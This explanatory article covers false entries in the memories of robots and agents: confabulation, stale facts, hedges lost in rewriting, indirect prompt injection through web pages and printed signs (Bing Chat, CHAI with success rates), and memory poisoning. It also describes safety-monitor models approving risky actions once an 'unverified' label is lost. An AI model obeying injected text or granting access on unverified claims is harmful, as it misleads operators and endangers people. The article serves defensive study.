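# Confabulation, prompt injection and data poisoning as threats to onboard knowledge bases in autonomous systems

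## What an onboard knowledge base is and how it is used

An onboard knowledge base is the lasting store of facts, observations and rules that an autonomous machine carries, or shares with its fleet, and consults when it decides what to do. Each item in it is called an entry, such as a caption with a place and time, a relation in a graph, or a rule. Robots, drones, vehicles and spacecraft have long carried maps and operating limits that engineers wrote and checked by hand. Language models now turn camera images, speech and documents into new entries, and search the existing entries to answer a question or pick a destination.

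An autonomous system may act on entries in its knowledge base that no person has read, so a false entry can send it to the wrong place. False entries come from the model's own errors (confabulation), instructions that someone hides in what the system observes (prompt injection), and records that someone plants (data poisoning). Leaks of private information from the knowledge base can add to the harm, as can people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves (automation bias).

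### The main forms

A rule base holds conditions and the responses they should trigger. At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Campanelli and Hiebl (2025), in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, built one for a satellite in a NASA simulator. A configuration file lists the telemetry values to watch, with their limits, rates of change and expected state transitions. Text files hold command definitions and contingency procedures. When a reading breaks a rule, the software logs an alert. If the operator then asks for a diagnosis, a language model looks up the matching procedure and proposes a command, such as switching off a non-essential load when power runs low. No command reaches the simulated spacecraft until the operator clicks to confirm it. The rules and the model ran on the ground side of the simulation, so the work did not test how a rule base would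 behave in orbit.

Semantic maps attach meanings to places ("loading bay", "blocked"), and scene graphs record objects as nodes and the relations between them as links. In *EmbodiedLGR*, Riva, Gargani and colleagues (2026) ran a graph memory on a physical robot. A small vision-language model (a language model that also takes images or video as input) lists the objects in each camera frame, and the software stores each object as a node with the robot's pose and the time. If the robot sees a "mug" close to where the graph already holds a "cup", the software checks the distance between the two sightings and the similarity of the two labels against set thresholds. If both tests pass, it treats them as one object, averages the positions and overwrites the time. Merging keeps the graph small, but a mistaken match can spoil a correct entry.

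A searchable store of past observations records what the machine saw, where and when. The next part describes one example in detail, ReMEmbR, a robot memory from NVIDIA and university researchers.

Agents' memory files are notes that a language-model agent (a model that runs in a loop and calls software tools) writes during one task and reads in a later one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, tested such notes and other forms of memory on 53 tasks in four simulated buildings. In one kind of task, a user tells the robot which of several mugs is theirs. Later, with an empty context, the robot must use only its notes to identify and fetch that mug. A note about "several mugs on the counter" is true but doesn't help, because it omits the colour that tells them apart. For every model they tested, camera frames together with scene graphs gave the highest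 overall success.

In July 2024 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a language model offline on a Hewlett Packard Enterprise computer aboard the International Space Station. Booz Allen's *Deploying a Large Language Model in Space* describes a system for searching instruction manuals and operational documents using ordinary language. It was an experiment, not a working part of the station, and Via Satellite (2024) reported that the team repeated the test four times with new queries within its command window. In *Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning*, Li and Whittle propose a fuller version for spacewalks, with flight rules, procedures and logs of earlier spacewalks in one searchable store. They have built a proof of concept.

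The location of a knowledge base matters, but descriptions of space assistants can leave it unclear. In July 2025, an astronaut on the space station commanded four robots on Earth with help from a chat assistant. *NealAI* (Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, 2025) presents the assistant as the first of its kind in a space telerobotics experiment. Its model and knowledge base both ran on the ground, beside the robots.

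### One entry in ReMEmbR: "aisle 7 is blocked"

Suppose a warehouse robot passes aisle 7 at 08:15, and its camera records a pallet lying across the entrance under a sign with the aisle's number. *ReMEmbR* (Anwar, Welsh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that cuts the video into three-second clips and passes six frames from each clip to a vision-language model, which writes the caption "aisle 7 is blocked by a pallet". A second model converts the caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or image. Texts or images with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The system stores the embedding and caption with the time and the robot's position, which is slightly different from the pallet's.

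The captioning model has to select which details of aisle 7 to record before anyone has asked about it, and any details it omits can't be recovered from the entry.

An hour later a supervisor says, "Take me to the blocked aisle." A language model turns the request into a search by text, position or time. This search, called retrieval, returns a handful of relevant entries, which the software places in the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces an output. If the entries do not answer the question, the model searches again, for up to three rounds, and then fills in a structured answer that includes coordinates. In the demonstration accompanying NVIDIA's *Using Generative AI to Enable Robots to Reason and Act with ReMEmbR*, those coordinates go straight to the path planner as a goal, and the robot drives there. No step between the caption and the goal checks the caption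 against the aisle itself.

Anwar and colleagues tried the system on a wheeled robot in a large office. The robot drove for 25 minutes to build the store, then led people to a shelf of crisps and to a lobby with a good view. When asked for the soda machine, it went to a water fountain that the captioning model had labelled a "silver machine". Their benchmark has 210 questions about robot videos from a university campus. The version with OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 61 percent of the questions about videos longer than seven minutes. A position counted as correct if it was within 15 metres of the target, which is a fair tolerance for a campus but could span several aisles in a warehouse.

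### What changes when a fleet shares the store

*Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to warehouse fleets. Its motivating case resembles aisle 7. Clutter partly blocks an aisle, the fleet manager (the software that assigns orders and routes) keeps sending robots through it, and days later an operator can see that tasks ran late but has no record of why. The system therefore keeps the store on a server at the site, where every robot adds entries and any question can be answered using all of them.

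Each robot uploads to the shared store an embedding of the video itself, a set of vision tokens (the intermediate numbers from which a language model can later write a description) and a compressed copy from which the server can reconstruct the scene. When an operator asks what is in aisle 7, the agent retrieves the entry and a language model writes the description at that point. The store holds no captions, partly because writing one took the original system 4.35 seconds of GPU time per clip. Yammine and colleagues calculate that 100 robots, each adding an entry every 12 seconds, would keep about 36 GPUs fully busy. Captions also restrict what a search can find. For example, "a forklift in a warehouse" may be accurate but leave out that the forklift blocks the aisle.

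This changes when a model can invent something. In the original ReMEmbR, a wrong caption goes into the store, where it can affect every later answer. In the fleet version, any wrong description arises when someone asks a question, and the stored tokens remain unchanged. The tokens gave the same text as the complete model in all 450 test cases, which shows that splitting the model loses nothing, but not that the descriptions were true.

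Searching the video directly, with no other change, also raised the share of relevant clips retrieved on the campus benchmark from 22.9 to 29.7 percent. With all the new models in place, the share was 24.6 percent, so about three quarters of the relevant clips never reached the model's context.

One kind of text still enters the store at write time. The server compares each new embedding with reference embeddings for an occupied aisle and a clear one, then attaches a verdict and a ready-made sentence about traffic ahead. Every ten seconds, a map service queries the agent about each robot's surroundings and colours the robot's zone based on the answer. In 914 frames from a simulated warehouse, the verdict was correct for 73.8 percent of the occupied scenes and 68.7 percent of the clear ones, an average of 71.3 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for the best caption-based method. Nearly a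 third of the clear scenes would still enter the shared store as occupied.

The agent that reads the verdicts did not catch these errors. It agreed with the stored verdict on 913 of 914 frames and was correct on 659, compared with 660 for the verdicts themselves. All 254 wrong verdicts therefore passed through unchanged, and the agent's only change made a right verdict wrong. Yammine and colleagues wanted the agent to pass the verdict on faithfully, but this result means that a language model reading the store should not count as a second check on its contents.

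Sharing the first robot's sighting in aisle 7 could spare all the others the detour. The developers list route planning with the map as future work, and it will need some care because, as they describe the map, a zone changes colour only when a robot inside it prompts a new answer. If the fleet manager steers every robot away from aisle 7, none will be there to make the observations that would correct a false "traffic" verdict.

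### A formal description

These systems have different parts but share a structure, (S, W, R), where S is the store, W is the write function and R is the retrieval function.

S is the set of entries. *RAVEN* (2026), another robot memory for navigation, represents each entry as a tuple mᵢ = (pᵢ, tᵢ, zᵢ, oᵢ) of pose, time, embedding and observation. ReMEmbR's entries fit the same form, with the caption as the observation.

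The write function W takes the current store S and a new input x, such as a clip, a spoken remark or a document, and returns an updated store, S′ = W(S, x). In ReMEmbR, W only adds entries, while in the graph memory of Riva and colleagues it also edits old ones. Each route by which content enters the store is a write channel, and a single machine can have several.

The retrieval function R takes the store S and a query q and returns a small subset, R(S, q). The model then answers from that subset alone. Anwar and colleagues write this as the approximation p(A | H, Q) ≈ p(A | R(S, q), Q), which means that the probability of an answer A to question Q given the robot's full history H should be close to its probability given only the retrieved subset. The approximation holds as long as the subset contains the information needed to answer Q and its entries are true.

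The usual R for text is top-k retrieval by cosine similarity. The system embeds the query, computes for every entry

cos(q, z) = (q · z) / (‖q‖ ‖z‖),

and returns the k entries with the highest values. The formula gives 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Take the question "Is aisle 7 blocked?" with the embedding q = (0.6, 0.8), and a store of three entries. The numbers are invented, and they have two dimensions where the fleet system uses 768. Every vector here has length 1, so the similarity is just the dot product; for the first entry it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

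| Entry | Time | Embedding | Similarity to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle 7 is blocked by a pallet | 08:15 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Aisle 7 is clear | 09:10 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |
| A forklift is charging at the dock | 09:05 | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 |

With k = 2, the model reads both entries about aisle 7 and can infer from the times that someone has moved the pallet. With k = 1, it reads only the older entry and reports a blockage that no longer exists. Similarity measures whether an entry is about the same thing as the question, not whether it is true or current, and statements with opposite meanings can score almost alike. In Yammine and colleagues' work on traffic verdicts, a clip's similarity scores for "occupied" and "clear" were so close that the team had to compare them directly instead of setting a threshold on either.

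### Why the onboard case is different

Many office tools also let a language model search a store of documents. If such a tool gets something wrong, a person usually reads the answer before anything happens, and can often open the source document. An autonomous machine may have no such reader within reach. Messages between Earth and Mars can take up to 24 minutes, according to Universe Today's *Astronauts on Long Missions Will Need Personal AI Assistants*. Because of this delay, DLR is developing METIS, an onboard assistant for deep-space crews that Silicon Saxony (2026) still described as a concept in July 2026. A lost network connection can also leave a machine without a human reader. NVIDIA runs ReMEmbR's captioning on the robot so that the store keeps growing when the network drops out, even though nobody can inspect it then.

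Onboard computers are small, which lowers the quality of entries and answers. Anwar and colleagues attribute the "silver machine" caption to the compressed three-billion-parameter model they used on the robot. On their longer videos, GPT-4o missed the target position by 46 metres on average, while an eight-billion-parameter model that could run locally missed by 165. In the fleet system, the robot's computer needs 11.8 seconds to embed one three-second clip. A second model that checked each entry would compete for the same processor. Booz Allen notes that power, heat and size limit onboard computing on the space station.

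Entries also persist and accumulate. Yammine and colleagues keep every memory in full and project that 100 robots would write 240,000 entries in an eight-hour day, or 7.2 million in a month, which is more than any staff could read. Old entries are also hard to verify because the scene may have changed. Wang and colleagues point out that once someone moves an object, its earlier position may no longer be observable. To confirm even a current entry, a robot may have to cross the building, whereas a software agent could reopen a file.

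In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) analysed the data flows of a ground robot that relies on a language model for planning. They observe that an injected instruction that would only produce misleading text in a chatbot can contribute to a collision in a robot or drive it into a restricted zone. They analysed a system model and did not count accidents, but their reasoning also applies to a false entry of any origin, because the planner cannot determine how the entry came about.

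### Five problems compared

The table below sorts the five problems by the step that fails. Write, store and retrieve correspond to W, S and R. Act is when the model or machine uses what it retrieved, and review is when a person checks the result. Privacy leakage exposes entries that may be accurate, and automation bias leads a person to accept a false entry that they could have caught but that had some other cause, so neither problem creates false entries itself.

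| Problem | Attacker needed? | Step that fails | Harm to truth or secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | No | Write; also act, when the model misstates true entries | Truth |
| Indirect prompt injection | Yes | Write, if the instruction enters the store; act, if the model obeys it | Mainly truth; secrecy if the instruction is to disclose data |
| Data poisoning | Yes | Store and retrieve; also write, if the attacker corrupts the model's training data | Truth |
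| Privacy leakage | Not always | Store and retrieve | Secrecy |
| Automation bias | No | Review | Truth, by letting existing errors stand |

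## Confabulation: false entries without an attacker

Confabulation is false content that a model produces and states as fact, with no attacker involved. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word for false output that a generative model states confidently. Most researchers call this hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) keeps the common word but notes that the error differs fundamentally from what a hallucinating person experiences.

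A false entry can also come from a faulty sensor, the passage of time or a lie. In a sensor error, the model accurately describes incorrect input, as when a bad position fix puts a real pallet in the wrong aisle. An outdated entry was correct when the model wrote it. Lying requires knowing that a statement is false and wanting others to believe it, and a model can confabulate without doing either.

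### Three test cases

The first and simplest case of confabulation is an invented object, as when a robot passes an empty aisle 7 and its captioning model writes "a pallet blocks the aisle". According to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), early research on these models concentrated on objects that appear in the caption but not in the image. Later work added wrong attributes and wrong relations between objects. Relations matter to a robot because a pallet beside an aisle and a pallet across it require different routes.

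Now suppose the pallet is real, the caption at 08:15 is correct, and someone moves the pallet at 08:40. The entry is then stale but not confabulated, and a better captioning model would have written the same thing. But if a supervisor asks at 09:00 and the model answers "aisle 7 is blocked", the model has introduced an error by turning a claim about 08:15 into a claim about the present.

The hardest case is a guess stored as fact. A worker says "I think aisle 7 might be blocked", and the software stores "Aisle 7 is blocked". This is confabulation if the aisle is clear, but not if it happens to be blocked, because the definition covers only false entries. The model had the same grounds for the entry either way. An audit that compares entries with the warehouse would therefore catch only the wrong guesses and miss the practice of storing guesses as fact.

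### Why models state guesses as facts

Kalai and colleagues trace confabulation to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen a person's birthday can only produce a plausible date. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

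Their argument compares writing a statement with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. For a model trained on error-free text, they prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and err_IIV ("is it valid?") is its error rate when it sorts an equal mix of valid and false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that are plausible, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and δ is usually small after pretraining. The output error is then at least about twice the sorting error. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

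A half-hidden pallet poses a similar problem for a captioning model. If nothing in the image shows whether the pallet reaches across the aisle, any definite caption is a guess. The mathematics can cover images as well as text, but Kalai and colleagues give only text examples and did not test robot captions, so applying their work to a warehouse is an inference.

The second stage is post-training, in which developers refine the model and measure it on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is more than zero however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this scoring, while the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

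They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 70 percent sure that an aisle is blocked would expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points for saying so, and would do better to answer that it can't tell.

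Human ratings push models in the same direction. Developers often use these ratings in training, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. The model then learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

Researchers disagree about how much hallucination better training could eliminate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a proof from computability theory that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, so developers would have to manage and disclose errors rather than eliminate them. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements. The practical dispute is therefore over how much usefulness to give up for fewer errors. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that larger models can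 judge fairly well which of their own answers to multiple-choice and true/false questions are right. Where that holds, the model's internal numbers can indicate likely errors that its text doesn't mention.

Designers of robot memories can add to a model's incentive to confabulate. *LVMem* (Khoruzhaya, Kalmykov and colleagues, 2026) extends ReMEmbR by linking each stored description to an image. Its captioning model must list specific objects with colours and counts, and may not hedge or use negation. The ban on negation is sensible, because "no ATM is visible" has an embedding close to that of a question about an ATM, so retrieval would return an unhelpful entry. But the ban on hedging means that a model unsure about a pallet must either assert it or leave it out. When the robot later passes the empty aisle, the new entry will list the shelves but not the pallet's absence, so its text won't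 contradict the old entry.

### Measured error in robot memories

A robot's wrong answers are easier to count than its false entries. Khoruzhaya and colleagues compared three memory systems on OC-NaVQA, a benchmark of 210 questions about seven recorded robot drives. One of the systems, DAAAM, is a scene graph that attaches captions to individual objects. The table gives the percentage of yes/no questions each system answered correctly, averaged over three runs, with two different models answering.

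| Memory system | With GPT-5-Mini | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| ReMEmbR | 56.7 | 65.2 |
| DAAAM | 73.3 | 43.5 |
| LVMem | 76.6 | 76.1 |

Even the best combination got almost a quarter of the questions wrong. These figures are not rates of confabulation, because a wrong answer can have other causes. ReMEmbR's captioning model left out objects such as cash machines and emergency poles, so retrieval returned irrelevant entries. Such omissions lower the score just as inventions do. The choice of frames also affects accuracy. With the same captioning model and number of frames, picking the frames in which the scene changed most raised yes/no accuracy from 55.7 to 64.7 percent.

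One question from the benchmark, about the colour of a horse sculpture, shows the difference between an error and a confabulation. LVMem fetched the image and correctly answered brown. The two text-based systems were both wrong. ReMEmbR suggested silvery grey but marked the answer as uncertain, because its memory mentioned only metal. DAAAM described the sculpture as dark at the top and silvery lower down, without indicating any uncertainty.

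Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, studied the captions themselves. They observe that existing robot memories treat a captioning model's output as if it were always right, so that an object seen from a bad angle can leave a wrong entry that nothing flags. Their method captions each object from three views and measures how far the captions disagree. It turns each caption into an embedding, gives more weight to captions that the model produced with low probability, and computes

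u = log det(ZᵀZ + λI),

where the columns of Z are the weighted embeddings and λ is a very small constant. The determinant is the squared volume that the embeddings span. For two captions of equal weight 1 whose embeddings have cosine similarity c, it is close to 1 − c². Two captions that nearly agree, with c = 0.96, give about 0.08, while two that differ widely, with c = 0.2, give 0.96. A higher score means more disagreement.

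On the same seven drives, this score marked 6,324 of 18,298 objects (34.6 percent) as uncertain enough to need extra views. Adding those views and merging the captions raised accuracy on descriptive questions from 71.1 to 76.1 percent. Adding views of randomly chosen objects raised it only to 71.6 percent, so the score seems to find the entries that need correcting.

The 34.6 percent depends on a cutoff that the researchers set at the most uncertain fifth of a separate calibration set, and two captions can differ in wording while both are true, so the figure is not an error rate. Undetected errors are more serious for a knowledge base. If the captioning model makes the same mistake from all three angles, the captions agree and the score stays low.

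The simulated warehouse traffic verdicts described earlier, 28 percent of which were wrong, come closer to a direct count of false entries, but no language model wrote them. None of these studies gives the share of false free-text captions in a working robot's memory.

### How rewriting turns a remark into a fact

Captions go more or less directly into the store, but another model often condenses spoken remarks and notes from earlier tasks first. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how this condensing affects a claim's certainty.

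The study used two memory products for software agents, mem0 and LangMem, which both use a language model to rewrite conversation as short standalone facts. A third store kept every message word for word. Kwon sent each store a passing remark that a fictional employee called Alice had become an "admin". Her true clearance was "viewer", the lowest of four levels. In a later session, an agent received the stored entry and had to grant, deny or escalate Alice's requests for access.

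Both products rewrote the remark as a flat fact in 100 percent of cases, compared with 0 percent for the verbatim store. This contrast is less impressive than it looks because the verbatim store could only score zero. Kwon counted an entry as rewritten if it asserted the clearance without any word showing who had said so, and the store puts "user:" before each message, which counts as such a word. The remarks were also casual but not really hedged, since none of the five phrasings contained "probably" or "I think".

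In a smaller test using remarks with real hedges, Kwon gave twelve "probably an admin" remarks and twelve rumours to Zep, a memory product built on a graph that tracks changes over time. Zep stored none of the "probably an admin" remarks as flat facts, but it stored 11 of the rumours that way. The rewriting can therefore turn hearsay into stated fact, though the result depends on the product and the kind of hedge.

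Kwon then bypassed the stores and put the false claim directly into the agent's context, in different wordings. Given the plain claim that Alice was an admin, each of the five models wrongly granted 81 percent of requests, which was every request an admin was allowed. Falsely adding that the "system of record" confirmed the claim made no difference. Attributing the claim to a user made almost no difference on four models and lowered the rate to 47 percent on the fifth.

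The wording mattered much more. When the claim said Alice was "probably" an admin, wrong grants fell to zero on the two Anthropic models and to between 24 and 40 percent on the other three. But four of the five models treated "reportedly" exactly like a plain assertion. In 18 of 19 such cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the weak evidence in its written reasoning and granted access anyway.

A simple tendency to say yes can't explain these results. Kwon reversed the test by giving Alice admin clearance and telling the agent that she was only a viewer. All three models tested then refused every legitimate request. Naming a source also made no difference when the wording test used a budget instead of a clearance.

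Retrieval is unlikely to distinguish the hedged entries from the unhedged ones. In the embedding model Kwon used, "probably an admin" had a similarity of 0.91 to the unhedged claim, and a confident paraphrase had a similarity of 0.90. A search for Alice's clearance would rank hedged and unhedged entries almost equally.

### Stale facts

The part of Kwon's study closest to the moved pallet involved no injection. In four constructed conversations, someone mentioned early on that Alice was an admin, and the talk then turned to other things. By the time of the requests, she was only a viewer. When the conversation included the correction, both mem0 and LangMem updated the entry, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, both kept the old fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69 percent) with mem0 and 12 of 16 (75 percent) with LangMem.

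Kwon writes that the stored fact shows no trace of its age, but the mem0 entry gave an approximate calendar date for the promotion, and the agent still relied on it. LangMem stored that the promotion happened "last week", which refers to a different week depending on when an agent reads it. A date helps only if something downstream uses it to decide whether a fact is too old. That limit depends on the fact, since a clearance from June may still be valid in October, while a report of a blocked aisle from this morning may already be out of date.

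A robot also has fewer chances to receive a correction. Someone who revokes a clearance usually records it somewhere, but a worker who moves a pallet may tell nobody. The correction takes effect only if a robot passes the aisle again and describes what it sees in a way that bears on the old entry, and retrieval then gives the model the newer entry.

### What helped in Kwon's tests

The obvious fix is to label doubtful entries. Kwon attached an "unverified" note to the false mem0 entry, and wrong grants fell from 72 percent of requests to between 28 and 52 percent, depending on the model. Some wrong grants remained because the claim beside the label was still worded as fact. When the memory was correct, the label also led one model to escalate 74 percent of the requests it should have decided.

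A stronger instruction not to trust the entry stopped the wrong grants in the access test, but only because the agents escalated every request, including those backed by a correct entry. Without a label, four of the five models made as many wrong grants from the message stored word for word as from the rewritten fact.

Asking the rewriting model to keep any hedge in the original remark worked better. This cut wrong grants on hearsay from 45 to 10 percent and left confident statements usable. Kwon acknowledges that it would do little against someone who writes a confident falsehood.

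A second source gave the best result. When three models could check the entry against a staff directory that listed Alice's true clearance, they decided every request correctly and escalated none. The directory was designed to be correct, so the test shows only the value of a reliable second source. For aisle 7, the equivalent would be checking the aisle again.

A single independent researcher ran the study using small constructed scenarios (the directory test had 30 cases per condition) about access control and budgets, not robots. It shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does in normal use. More capable models did better. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5 percent of requests on hearsay, while an open model with 30 billion parameters treated every hedge in the main wording test as a plain fact. The models that fit on a robot today are usually even smaller, so onboard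 systems may be more exposed, but Kwon did not test models of that size.

### How unverified claims gain the standing of verified ones

A claim can also lose its "unverified" label when one program passes it to another. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured this with models acting as safety monitors, which read a short note and approve or refuse an action. The main test used 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to data. One version of the note marked the authorisation as unverified and attributed it to another agent. Another version stated only that the action was authorised.

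Hu calls the difference in approval rates the status-loss effect:

Δ_status = p_lost − p_visible.

When the marking disappeared, approval rose from 5 to 60 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 9 to 98 percent on Qwen2.5-14B. A third version of the note, which said that someone had verified the authorisation, produced nearly the same rates as the unmarked version, 61 percent on Llama and 98 percent on Qwen. Without the marking, both monitors therefore treated the unchecked claim like a checked one.

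Qwen already approved 75 percent of the risky actions when authorisation was not mentioned, so much of its jump from 9 to 98 percent comes from the deterrent effect of the word "unverified", and less from the persuasive force of the bare claim. Llama shows the effect of a bare claim more clearly, since it approved 24 percent with no claim and 60 percent with an unsupported one. Some other monitors ignored the "unverified" marking altogether. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, approved 4 percent with no claim and 99 percent with a claim explicitly marked as unverified.

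Ordinary processing sometimes removed the marking, without any attacker. Hu had five models summarise such notes and five compress them for storage in memory, and two stronger models judged whether a reader could still tell that the claim was unverified. The summaries lost this information in 10 to 13 percent of cases, mostly with the smallest model, and the memory notes lost it in 36 to 90 percent. The memory figures are more relevant here because compression is the step that most resembles writing to a knowledge base. No person checked the judges' labels.

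In a complete chain of summary, memory and monitor, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5 percent to 57–81 percent across three monitors. With the original label in place, the monitors had also refused 47–100 percent of safe requests, but after the chain they refused none. Losing the label made the monitors less cautious about all requests, and they never distinguished safe requests from risky ones very well.

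A warning can fail even when a summary keeps its wording, if the summary separates it from the claim it qualifies. Hu switched to a better summariser, which preserved the warning's wording 98 percent of the time, but two monitors still approved 43 and 48 percent of the risky actions. The summaries tended to state the authorisation first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end. This fits Kwon's finding that a model can easily ignore a label next to a confidently worded sentence.

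Hu's study, like Kwon's, has one author and used software agents. Its risky actions are office tasks. The monitors in the main test were mostly small open models, which makes the study more relevant to onboard computers, but no test has yet confirmed the effect in a robot that reads "aisle 7 is clear (unverified)" and must decide whether to enter.

### How false entries accumulate

A low error rate can still produce many false entries, because machines write so often. Take one entry every 12 seconds, the interval that Yammine and colleagues used in their estimate for a warehouse fleet. That is five entries a minute, or 300 an hour, for each robot. The number of false entries is

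F = N × r × T × ε,

where N is the number of robots, r the entries per robot per hour, T the hours and ε the share of entries that are false. Fifty robots working for eight hours write 50 × 300 × 8 = 120,000 entries. If 1 percent are false, the store gains 1,200 false entries in a single shift.

The 1 percent rate is assumed for easy arithmetic, not measured. At 0.1 percent the total would be 120, and at 5 percent it would be 6,000.

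Most of these entries will never matter, because no one will ask about them. The risk depends on how often one reaches the model's context. If errors were independent and retrieval returned five entries at random, the chance that at least one was false would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. With three rounds of five different entries, the chance would be about 14 percent.

In practice, errors are correlated. If the captioning model mistakes a reflection on the floor of aisle 7 for a pallet, it will probably make the same mistake on the next pass, and so will the next robot with the same model. The resulting captions will have similar embeddings, so retrieval will tend to return them together. The answering model may then receive five entries that seem to confirm each other but repeat the same mistake.

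The calculation also leaves out staleness. Even if the captioning model never made a mistake, some of its entries would become outdated. When someone moves a pallet that twenty robots have recorded, all twenty entries go out of date at once.

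## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what the machine observes

A captioning model can describe a pallet that isn't there on its own, but a person can also introduce a falsehood by leaving text where the machine will read it. Prompt injection means using text to make a language model do something its operator did not want. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the model's chat window. Indirect prompt injection requires no access to the system, because the attacker puts the text in something the model will read during its normal work, such as a web page, a delivery note or a sign on a wall.

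### Why a model obeys text it should only read

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and argues that letting a language model retrieve documents blurs the line between data and instructions. Ordinary software keeps the two apart. A well-written program stores a customer's name as a value and never runs it as code. A language model receives its operator's rules, the user's question and any retrieved document as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts a continuation from all of it. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and nothing in the sequence firmly separates the operator's instructions from a stranger's. Marking a document as untrusted makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it, but the mark only influences the prediction, as the rest of the input does.

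*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness. When a context mixes several sources, the model can't reliably tell which source a statement came from. It may therefore give a sentence on a stranger's notice as much weight as one from the supervisor. Kwon's access tests also suggest this, since naming the source of a claim made little difference to most of the models.

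Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. They hid instructions in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, and the model followed these instructions, usually for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but the same kind of prompt worked when it came from a web page. They reported no success rates for these demonstrations. The attack also worked on a code-completion tool in small examples, but it was much weaker inside larger programs.

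### One act or a lasting entry

Suppose aisle 7 is clear, but someone tapes a sheet of paper to the rack at its entrance telling robots to turn back. A robot reads the sheet and turns round. If nothing else happens, the store S is unchanged, and the next robot drives through once a worker removes the sheet.

But if reading the sheet also causes a write, the new store S′ = W(S, x) contains an entry such as "aisle 7 is closed". Removing the sheet doesn't remove the entry. Robots that never saw the sheet can retrieve the entry days later, with no further action by the attacker. Causing a harmful entry to be stored this way is called memory poisoning.

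Greshake and colleagues built an early example by giving a GPT-4 chat program a simple store for notes. Injected text led the model to save part of that text in its notes. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then resumed the pirate accent that the injected text called for, a harmless stand-in for whatever an attacker might want. The model had stored an instruction, which took effect again when the model read it. A stored falsehood such as "aisle 7 is closed" contains no instruction, but it can still affect a planner that treats it as true.

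A robot's memory can also preserve an instruction that the robot ignored. ReMEmbR, for example, might accurately record that a sheet on the rack has an instruction for robots to turn back. A later question about aisle 7 could then bring that caption into the context of another model, which might follow the instruction. Wang and colleagues distinguish memories that a writer model fills from memories that only archive camera frames. An archive has no writer model for an attacker to influence, but the words on the sheet remain in the frame for any vision-language model that retrieves it. This follows from how the stores work, and the experiments below did not test it.

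### CHAI: signs in a camera's view

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which a sign changes one decision. The attacker can show a printed sign or a display to a vehicle's camera but can't touch the vehicle, break into its software or see the model's internal numbers. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the task and the operator's standing instructions to the model, can test signs on the same model beforehand, and has pictures of the general scene, though not the exact frame the camera will take. Burbano and colleagues argue that standing instructions often appear in product documentation or leak.

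This preparation matters because plain signs often failed to change the model's answer. In a driving test with pedestrians on a crossing, the model correctly chose to stop despite signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed", but it drove on when "Proceed" appeared in different colours. CHAI therefore searches first for wording that tends to change the model's answer, then for the combination of wording and colours that works best across many images.

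The researchers tried it on three tasks:

- A drone making an emergency landing must choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof. The images came from a driving and city simulator.
- A driving agent called DriveLM looks at six camera views and picks an action. The images were real street photographs, with the sign added digitally.
- A drone running CloudTrack, a system that finds an object from a verbal description, searches for a police car from Santa Cruz. The attacker labels a civilian car. These images were also simulated.

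The attack against OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 72.8 percent of landing trials and 81.8 percent of driving trials on the images used to design the signs. For aerial tracking, Burbano and colleagues state a top rate of 95.5 percent in their introduction, but their detailed results show 92.0 percent with GPT-4o and 92.5 percent with InternVL, an open model with eight billion parameters. The next table gives the rates on images not used to design the signs, which is closer to what an attacker would face. "Without sign" is how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer when no sign was present.

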